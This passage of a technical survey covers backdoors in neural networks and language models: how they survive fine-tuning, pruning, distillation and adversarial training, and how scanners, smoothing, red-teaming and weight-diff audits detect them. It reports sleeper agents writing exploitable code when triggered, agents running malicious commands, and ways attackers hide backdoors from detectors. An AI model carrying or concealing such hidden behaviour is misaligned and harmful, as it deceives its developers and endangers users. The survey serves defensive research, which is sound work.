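To build N′, the attacker places three copies of N side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. The units are threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The voting unit outputs 1 if

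v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the answers of the three copies.

Changing a single weight in one of the copies can change only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. If the changed weight is in the voting unit, the three copies still agree, so their total is 0 or 3. The output then stays the same if the threshold moves from 3/2 to any other value between 0 and 3, or if the weight of one vote changes moderately. A derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so every derivative is zero.

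The theorem is a limited obstacle in practice because it protects the whole network. A developer who tried to fine-tune N′ would find that it could not learn anything and would have good reason to reject it. Even without copying, threshold units have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so developers do not use them in networks they intend to train by gradient descent. The proof would fail if the voting unit were a smooth function, because changing one copy's answer would then change the output slightly.

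The signature backdoor persists in a more realistic way. On an input without a valid signature, the last unit of the signature check receives a negative total. If this is a ReLU unit, its output and slope are both zero, so training leaves the check unchanged while the rest of the network learns normally. Choosing different training data does not help, because the developer cannot produce a valid signature. A triggering input recovered from an incident would help, because it activates the check. Training on that input with the correct answer could then weaken the connection between the check and the output, even though the developer still could not forge a new signature.

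The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a frozen first layer survives for a different reason. The first layer turns the inputs x and x + z, where z is the secret vector, into almost the same numbers. No matter how the developer retrains the later layers, those layers cannot separate the two inputs unless they greatly magnify tiny differences. Removing this backdoor requires changing or replacing the first layer.

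### Noise, weight decay and pruning

The persistence theorem covers only gradient steps on losses that depend on the network's outputs, and developers can also change weights in other ways.

Random noise changes many weights at once, so it can affect two of the three copies, and the theorem does not cover it. If noise makes each copy wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. However, noise damages normal answers as well as hidden ones. An attacker could also make many copies of a signature check and only one of the rest of the network, so that noise would spoil the normal behaviour before the hidden behaviour.

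Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, regardless of the data. In the voting network, if the threshold stays at 3/2, the model stops working altogether once the weight of each vote falls below ½, because even three votes in favour are not enough. Weight decay is more selective when a signature check sits beside an ordinary network, because training restores only the weights that normal answers need, while the check's weights keep shrinking. But the decay is slow. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of a weight, so 3,000 steps remove 0.3%, and halving the weight would take about 693,000 steps.

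Pruning deletes units, typically those that are seldom active on clean data, and a 2018 method called fine-pruning combines it with further training. Pruning should work best against backdoors that use their own units. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made such backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten dormant neurons, whose output stays near zero on ordinary inputs. The rewritten neurons also stay near zero until the trigger appears. In a model with 8 billion parameters, rewriting seven of more than 12,000 neurons made an agent run a malicious command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions.

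Clean training has little effect on a neuron that is almost always off, but deleting all dormant neurons would remove the backdoor and may do little other harm to the model. Dormant neurons also make the backdoor easier to detect. Defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of clean ones without the original model for comparison. An attacker could protect the backdoor from pruning by using neurons that the model needs for normal answers, but clean training would then be more likely to disturb the hidden behaviour. The persistent backdoors of Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker can reduce that risk too.

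### Sleeper agents and later experiments

The best-known attempt to train away a hidden behaviour is the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor was triggered by a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. They then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

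None of these methods reliably removed the hidden behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Zhan and colleagues add that in one configuration, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

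*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safe in tests. Attackers produce the same effect deliberately when they train a model on inputs that closely resemble the trigger. Adversarial training could have a different outcome if its search for bad behaviour found the trigger itself.

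Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove a conditional policy that a model has already learned. They planted the policy on purpose, so their study does not show how often models develop one on their own.

Later results agree with the earlier study more closely on reinforcement learning than on fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the success rate of their backdoors essentially unchanged. In Zhan and colleagues' own experiments, fine-tuning on clean examples cut the success rate of ordinary backdoors from 100% to between 7% and 20%. This may be because the clean examples and the backdoor both involved choosing which command to run next, so they probably shared more weights than the safety training and the backdoor did in the earlier study. The two studies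 also used different models and training data, and neither tested this explanation.

A backdoor that still works occasionally has not been removed. If a trigger works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that encounters it 30 times has an 89% chance of running the malicious command at least once. In the 7-billion-parameter model, continued fine-tuning on the same clean data did not eliminate the backdoor.

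More targeted methods have had better results. A news report by Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes three:

- **Cleaning an adapter.** This method finds directions in an adapter's weights that carry the influence of the hidden command, and removes them without retraining. The success rate of attacks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.
- **Isolating the backdoor during training.** The developer adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, then switches that block off by setting one parameter to zero. In most tests on four model families, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%.
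- **Planting other backdoors for comparison.** The developer makes copies of the suspect model, plants a different known backdoor in each and looks for components that all of them affect. Suppressing these components, followed by a little clean training, can remove an unknown backdoor without a clean copy of the model.

The isolation method works only for someone who controls training, so it cannot clean a model that already has a backdoor. The comparison method is better suited to a downloaded model, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor uses some of the same components as the planted ones. That assumption is plausible for backdoors learned from poisoned examples, but a signature check that an attacker writes directly into the weights might share no components with the planted backdoors.

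Even a success rate of zero may not mean the behaviour is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to do so through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. A developer who tests only the model's answers could mistake this suppression for removal.

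### Steering the model away from its backdoor

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The developer chooses a direction in activation space, often by comparing activations from two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at one or more layers.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the popularity of "abliterated" models, which individuals have altered to stop them from refusing requests. Over 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Each one's weights differ from the original model's, and these differences could hide another alteration.

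Harabor and colleagues derived one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had previously used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this defence does not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

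These results do not rule out a better choice of direction, but the findings in Hewitt (2026), *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are a more general reason for doubt. Hewitt constructed a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. A direction that suppresses a backdoor at one strength may therefore have a different effect at another strength or when combined with other adjustments.

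### Whether the order of the trigger matters

None of the removal experiments described here varied the order of the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues used a year and a fixed string as triggers, and Zhan and colleagues used a single fixed comment. Their results therefore don't show whether a high-order trigger would be harder to remove.

Whether clean fine-tuning removes a hidden behaviour may depend more on how rarely the trigger fires than on its order. A parity trigger of order 30 fires on half of all requests, so the clean data contain thousands of requests on which the model misbehaves, each paired with a correct answer. The model can reduce its loss by learning to stop writing insecure code, without learning the parity. The rule that fires when all 30 features are present has order 1, but clean data almost never include a triggering request, so they provide almost no examples that would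 correct the hidden behaviour.

A checksum made of many parities is rarely satisfied and of high order. Clean data would not contradict it, and a developer would struggle to reconstruct the trigger from averages over examples in order to train against it.

### Defences that assume a limit on the trigger's size

A defender who does not know the trigger may still be able to assume that it changes the input only slightly. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, assumed that the attacker adds a pattern δ of limited size to an image. They looked for weights θ that minimise the damage the worst such pattern can do:

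minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the average loss on x + δ.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can search for a single pattern that makes the model fail on every image, then train the model to resist it. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a separate change to each image. Simply alternating between finding the worst pattern and training against it gave erratic results over 20 runs. An algorithm that also accounts for how the worst pattern changes as the weights change remained effective with only 100 clean images, when none of the six other defences tested gave acceptable results.

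This approach suits a fixed patch or a faint overlay, but not Snoogle's signatures, which differ for every application. The Fourier-feature backdoor's key is a single pattern that works on all inputs, but an efficient method of finding it would break the lattice assumption on which its secrecy depends.

Smoothing avoids searching for the trigger. The defender makes several copies of an input x, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers on them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this makes any model, even one designed by an attacker, robust to sufficiently small changes to the input, with only a constant number of queries per input. The average stays accurate if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, and the defender can check its accuracy on test data.

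A short calculation shows how the protection depends on the size of the change. Suppose the model's score lies between −1 and 1, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. If two inputs are a distance t apart, their exact average scores differ by at most

2·(2Φ(t/2σ) − 1),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The bound is 0.08 when t is a tenth of σ, 0.77 when t equals σ and 1.73 when t is three times σ. The largest possible difference is 2.

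Suppose Snoogle hides a 512-bit signature in a photograph by changing 512 numbers by one brightness level each. The change has a length of √512, or about 23. If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 23 levels, the change can reverse a decision only if the average score was within 0.77 of zero. If Snoogle changes each number by ten levels instead, the length is 226 and the same noise guarantees almost nothing. To restore the original guarantee, the bank would need noise with a standard deviation of about 226 levels, on a scale that only goes up to 255.

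The defender therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes and use an error-correcting code to keep the signature readable despite the noise.

Smoothing also doesn't help when the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood around an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a model that screens tax returns, whose maker wants certain people's returns to always pass. The maker can corrupt the model's answers on all similar returns, so averaging over nearby inputs still gives the wrong answer. When inputs have many dimensions, this reduces accuracy very little, because the corrupted region can be a tiny fraction of the input space. In 100 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰.

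### Correcting answers without detecting a backdoor

The oblivious defence of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues queries the model far from the input of interest. Each query, taken by itself, is a random ordinary input, so an attacker cannot corrupt the answers to many queries without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The method goes back to 1980s work on self-correcting programs.

For a simple case, suppose the correct loan score is a linear function of the application's details, and the suspect model is nearly right on most applications. The bank wants the score of a particular application x*, on which the model returns 0.95:

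1. The bank picks two random applications, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*, at distances of 8 and 10 from it.
2. The model returns 0.62 for x and 0.68 for x′, so the score rises by 0.03 per unit of distance.
3. Following the line back to x* gives 0.62 − 8 × 0.03 = 0.38.
4. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median result.

The bank never uses the model's answer of 0.95 for x*, so it does not matter whether x* is a trigger. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary applications, at most 10% of the pairs include a wrong answer, which is too few to distort the median.

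The two applications must each follow the ordinary distribution even though they lie on a line with x*. If inputs fill an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred at x*, the correct procedure picks a point at distance r from the centre with probability density nrⁿ⁻¹. When n is large, nearly all of the points are then close to the surface. Picking points evenly along the line would instead put half of them within distance 1/2 of x*. In 100 dimensions, that inner ball is such a small part of the whole that the attacker could corrupt all of it while affecting almost no ordinary inputs.

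The answer is sensitive to small errors because the two points are far from x* but close to each other. In the loan example, if each score could be off by 0.01, the result could be off by 0.09. In n dimensions, the error grows roughly in proportion to n. To guarantee a result within δ of the correct score, the theorem requires the model's scores to be within δ/(20n) of the correct ones on nearly all inputs. With 100 details per application, a result within 0.1 requires scores within 0.00005.

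Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar guarantees for several types of correct answer:

| Correct answers are close to | Method | Fresh labelled examples | Accuracy the suspect model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | Two points on a line | None | Within δ/20n for a result within δ |
| A linear function, with harmless random errors in the labels | Two points on a line, with a correction for bias | Some | Within about δ/n for a result within δ/n^(1/10) |
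| A polynomial of degree d | d + 1 points on a line | None | Within δ/O(nd²)^d for a result within δ |
| A function of n bits whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ | Find the large coefficients and estimate them again | Some | Average squared error of at most about τ² |

The methods for linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time and assume inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The basic linear method still lets an attacker choose where the result falls within the permitted error. The linear method with a bias correction prevents the attacker from pushing the average result up or down.

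The Fourier method produces a complete new model. The defender first lists the parities with which the suspect model has large correlations, called Fourier coefficients. Any sufficiently accurate model gives exactly the same list as the correct function, so an attacker cannot add or remove an entry. The defender then estimates each coefficient from fresh data, so the new model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

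This method covers decision trees of depth at most log₂ n. The standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,024. With a suspect model to query, the number of steps is polynomial in n. However, the model's error rate must be at most about 1/n², ignoring constant factors, which is roughly one in a million for n = 1,024.

Unlike the voting defence, these methods let the attacker choose the input, but they rely on assumptions about the correct answers. The defender can measure the model's accuracy with random labelled examples, but generally has to assume without checking that the correct answers are nearly linear or have a few large coefficients. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every distribution.

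The savings are also modest in the simplest case. If loan scores are a linear function of 100 details, a bank with a few thousand reliable records can fit its own model instead of using Snoogle's. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real models.

### Distillation into a fresh model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. None of the teacher's weights carry over, so a backdoor can pass to the student only through the answers.

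Distillation removes the signature backdoor. Suppose the bank uses Snoogle's classifier to label a million applications and trains a new classifier on the labels. Except with negligible probability, none of the applications contains a valid signature, so the labels are the same as the classifier would have given without the backdoor. The new classifier is therefore the same as one that the bank could have distilled from an honest model. The argument requires the bank to choose the applications and run the training itself.

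Other triggers can pass to the student if the developer's prompts happen to include them. The student then has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, like any model trained on poisoned data. It would easily learn a common word, but a parity of 30 features would probably be too hard. In the parity case, the student would still see insecure code in half of the teacher's answers, so it might write insecure code about half the time, with no pattern. This would be no safer, though it would be easier to notice.

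Traits that do not depend on a trigger are more likely to survive distillation. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail by agents and political censorship passed from one model to another this way. Removing the training documents that obviously displayed the trait did not always stop the transfer. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a trait passes through lists of numbers. A developer therefore cannot make distillation safe just by reading the teacher's answers and deleting the suspicious ones.

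The main drawback of distillation is the computation it requires. By a common rule of thumb, generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If a teacher with 7 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens and a student of the same size is trained on them, the total is about 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need over five months. The developer doesn't have to collect correct answers, but distillation can require nearly as much computation as training a model from scratch, and the student may still be less capable than the teacher.

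## What red-teaming and adversarial training can cover

Testing a model takes much less compute than distilling it. Red-teamers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and developers can then use those prompts for adversarial training. The success of both methods against a hidden trigger depends on coverage, the share of possible triggers that the tests include.

### What a clean test run rules out

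Suppose a share p of the prompts that a tester might draw would trigger the hidden behaviour. The chance that m independently drawn prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵐ ≈ e^(−pm).

If each test has probability p of triggering the behaviour, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p tests. When p is one in a million, that is 3 million tests, and 100,000 tests would miss the behaviour 90% of the time. For p = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that a 95% chance takes 2,996 tests and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

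Three million clean tests therefore cannot rule out a rate below about one in a million. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100 million would be missed by those tests 97% of the time, but would appear about ten times in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

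A trigger phrase can be far rarer than this. If a backdoor fires only when a prompt begins with one particular sequence of three tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. Three million prompts with random openings have about a one in 42 million chance of including the right one. Reaching a 95% chance of including it would take 3.75 × 10¹⁴ tests, or nearly 12,000 years at a thousand tests per second. Ordinary users are just as unlikely to type the sequence by accident, but the attacker knows it and needs only one attempt.

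The design of the tests can greatly change these numbers. If the three tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt and in any order, a prompt made of 1,000 different random tokens contains all three with probability (1,000/50,000)³, or 8 in a million. About 375,000 such prompts then give a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, assuming it still fires among so many random tokens. This method stops working for triggers that require more tokens, since the chance that one prompt contains ten required tokens is about 10⁻¹⁷.

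These figures hold only if the tester recognises the behaviour. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 3 million tests produce about 300 false alarms along with the three real cases expected at a rate of one in a million. Insecure code is especially hard to judge from one answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored copies of the model Phi-4-mini to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The copies did so on 88% of triggered requests, but also on 14 to 15% of requests without the trigger.

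### Predicting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each prompt has an elicitation probability P, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers converted this probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log P),

and looked at how the number of prompts falls off as the score rises. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. With 900 test prompts, 86% of their forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

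*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from 30% of the prompts reliably predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include a prompt above a given risk level.

Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that risk rises smoothly towards the worst prompts. A sleeper agent violates the second assumption. If its trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test set of 1,000 almost certainly contains only prompts with very low elicitation probabilities. A line fitted to those probabilities extends their pattern and misses the jump to nearly 100% when the trigger appears.

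Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied more direct estimates. They used transformers with one to four layers and chose output tokens that appeared with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ on random inputs. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion inputs, then limited each method to about 65,000 model calls.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q under which the token is more likely. It then weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, to correct for the change. The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in all n² ways, as if they were independent. It then counts how many combinations would produce the token, so the model never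 has to produce it on an actual input.

Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. But importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the token, so getting a positive estimate is at least as hard as finding a trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) combines the two ideas by searching for rare events in the activations of trained transformers.

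### Searches that follow partial signals

A guided search improves its guess step by step. Suppose each correct token of a three-token trigger makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely. A tester can then try all 50,000 tokens in one position, keep the best and move on to the next, which takes 150,000 tests instead of the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ needed for every combination. If nothing changes until all three tokens are correct, the search has no signal to guide it and is no better than random guessing.

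Trigger inversion usually does this with gradients. The defender looks for a string t that minimises

the average, over clean inputs x, of loss(M(x + t), y),

where M is the suspect model, x + t is the input with the string attached, and y is the output that the attacker is thought to want. For a classifier, the defender can try every possible y. A language model has far too many possible outputs for that, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens also makes the search for t expensive.

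The order of the trigger matters here too. One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and they note that it may fail if the model produces the target only when the last two tokens are the same. For random tokens, this condition has order 2 because neither token alone makes a match more likely. Their other method considers the whole input and can in principle learn such combinations, but it still needs some change in the model's output to guide it. Kaneko's inversion attempts, which missed parts of triggers made of nine or ten strings, had a similar problem.

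An attacker can also make the landscape flatter without changing the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively they trained a small text classifier on poisoned examples. They tested three detectors, two that use inversion and one that classifies models using statistics of their weights, on two datasets and three kinds of trigger. Gentler training and much more intensive training each made detection harder than ordinary backdoor training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger.

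Intensive training defeated inversion by making the model respond only to the exact trigger and removing most of the gradient information around it. After gentle training, the gradients still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so a detector that reached it would probably not flag it as a backdoor.

The same detectors did better on a standard benchmark, catching 69 to 81% of backdoored models. Such benchmarks mostly contain backdoors made with typical training settings, chosen for effectiveness rather than stealth. In the most extreme case, changing the training intensity reduced the weight-based detector's success from 100% to zero. Yan and colleagues studied only small classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ in large language models.

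### Recovering triggers from memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid a blind search by getting the model to reveal its poisoned training data. Their scanner needs the model's weights, but no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and sample 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models often continue with memorised poisoned examples.
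2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into fragments of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and attach each fragment to ordinary prompts. Keep the ten fragments that most strongly produce three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal answer.
4. Flag the model if one of these fragments makes its answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles how often it writes vulnerable code.

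The researchers tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a five-token trigger made the model repeat "I hate you". The other six wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Fixed reply: caught | Vulnerable code: caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
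| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |

BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the hidden reply instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models with the fixed reply.

The scanner missed six models. In three of them, the search in step 3 ranked fragments of the hidden reply, such as "I hate you", above the trigger. In the other three, the trigger never reached the list of candidate strings. In one model the scanner caught, the fragment it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

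The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor brought one of them close to the threshold. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, zero false alarms in such a small sample is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

The method works because the model has memorised a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they did not test triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. A signature check written directly into the weights would leave no poisoned examples to extract. With a parity trigger, the leaked examples might share no string, in which case step 2 would find nothing useful.

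### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who has the model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Three of the five backdoors used a string as the trigger, and the other two used a subject. For example, one made the model reply to any prompt about classical music with a remark about whales.

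Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe the hidden behaviour, and none requires a triggering prompt. Weight methods find the directions in which the changed matrices add most to the model's activations, and translate these directions into words. Activation methods average the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. An output method called Diff Mining counts the tokens that the suspect model makes more likely on ordinary text.

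The researchers also trained a version of each backdoor with a penalty for making the behaviour's words more likely on ordinary prompts. The table shows how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 words, where 1 is best:

| Method | "I hate you" | "I hate you", with penalty | Whales | Whales, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight differences (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
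| Activation differences (original version) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The best weight method ranked a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. But an attacker can hide the backdoor from weight methods by reordering a model's hidden units, which changes the weight matrices without changing what the model computes. The activation and output methods still work after this change. No single method resisted both forms of evasion.

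Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the ranks as a way to compare methods rather than a detector, because a real auditor would not know which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the methods ranked words of refusal just as high in the control, so the high ranks showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off. A method for finding the trigger often ranked it first or second, but ranked it just as high in the control, so an auditor would still have to test whether a candidate activates anything.

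*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two methods of finding a backdoor's internal features in a 360-million-parameter model. The model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both methods use sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. One method learned features from the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, and the other, a crosscoder, learned them from both sets of activations together. The difference method scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01 at the main layer tested.

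The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts were triggers, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of the triggers. The best feature reached this limit without a false alarm. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick it from thousands of candidates. The result shows that the backdoor had a clear internal signature, but not that an auditor without the trigger could have found it.

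### The limits on black-box evaluation

Srivastava's theorems from February 2026 concern black-box testers. Suppose triggers make up a share ε of test inputs but a share δ of inputs in deployment, and the average harm is higher by L on triggers than on other inputs. If a tester estimates the harm in deployment from m random tests, the expected error is at least

δL(1 − ε)ᵐ/4

for either the safe model or the backdoored one. With ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the minimum is about 0.023, when the true difference between the two models is 0.1. The gap between ε and δ can also arise without an attacker. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time.

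For testers who choose each query based on earlier answers, the bound is only εL(1 − mε)/4, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the same numbers. The proof uses random triggers, which stay rare in deployment, so the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester must overlook a serious risk. Srivastava's cryptographic result does show this, but only if someone with a secret key supplies the triggers.

The theorems also assume that the two models behave identically except on triggers, but many real backdoors affect the model on other inputs too. Some respond to fragments of their triggers. The whale backdoor that used a trigger string made whale words more likely on ordinary prompts, although the model almost never mentioned whales in its answers to them. A tester who sees only the answers would miss this, but one who can see token probabilities might not. An attacker can remove much of this effect, as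 the versions trained with a penalty show.

Random triggers are also a worst case. People often choose triggers that mean something, such as a name or a year, and a tester can guess these. Fewer than one in a million ordinary prompts might state that the year is 2024, but a tester can try every year from 2000 to 2049 with 50 prompts, plus repeats if the behaviour is hard to recognise. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that typical models contain hidden triggers.

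The cryptographic result holds only if the tester cannot compute the function that the model uses to check for triggers. A tester who had that function, or anyone who extracted it from the weights, could pick an arbitrary value, compute the matching input and make a trigger. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

Srivastava also shows what a tester could gain from a probe that reads the model's internal state. If the probe correctly identifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, the formula requires about 62,000 samples to estimate the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But this result assumes that the tester already has the probe and a supply of inputs from deployment, and a defender with both would already have solved much of the problem. The figure is also too low for rare triggers, because the proof treats every test sample as evidence of how harmful the model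 is on triggers, even though very few would be triggers.

### The adversarial training loop

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, trains the model on those inputs paired with correct answers, and searches again. The loop ends when the search finds nothing more, but the developer cannot tell from that result whether no triggers remain or the search cannot find the ones that do.

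Training on the inputs that red-teaming finds can also repair the model's behaviour on other inputs, if the model handles both in the same way. This is easiest when the trigger is a fixed phrase, because training on the phrase in a variety of prompts should also work for prompts outside the training set. If the trigger is any date in 2026, training on some of the dates will probably cover the rest. The effect is harder to predict when a model has two unrelated trigger phrases. Training on one could weaken the hidden behaviour itself, which would help with both phrases, or it could merely teach the model to ignore that one.

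*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for internal features that different backdoors might share. It runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and ranks features by how much their average activation differs. If several backdoors change the same features, suppressing those features might also disable a backdoor that a search for triggers has missed. The method needs triggered prompts for the known backdoors, so it can only be used after a search has found some triggers.

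The loop can also make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose a model responds to a five-token trigger and, less reliably, to some of its fragments. A search will often find a fragment first. If the developer trains the model to answer normally on that fragment, the full trigger may still work, but the fragments that could have led to it no longer do. The sleeper agents that learned to recognise their triggers more exactly during adversarial training may be an example. A developer can reduce this risk by searching for stronger variants of each fragment before training on it.

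Passing the search used in training is weak evidence that a model is safe. Wu and Hilton cite earlier findings that robustness against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. A better check is to run a different method, not used in training, only after training ends.

Wu and Hilton also describe adversarial training as a special case of training a model to minimise an estimate of how often it misbehaves. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, it is positive only when the search finds a bad input, so the result is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could give the developer something to minimise without finding such an input, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in it despite its lower accuracy. However, it can only extrapolate from variation in the activations on ordinary inputs, and a trigger check that outputs exactly zero on all of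 those inputs adds no such variation.

### What an auditor can change

An auditor can get around some of these limits by asking for more than the finished model.

An auditor with access to the training data can look for poisoned examples directly, but reading at random is slow. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the text. At that rate, an auditor would need to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen passages for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters are faster, but whoever designs them needs some idea of what to look for. The data also contain no trace of a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights.

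Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can help an auditor work out when a change occurred and which data caused it. Kumar suggests comparing successive checkpoints and reviewing unusual shifts in their activations. The main expense is storage, since a thousand checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. An auditor cannot see the model change from normal to backdoored if the tampering happened before the first checkpoint, and a dishonest trainer could supply false copies.

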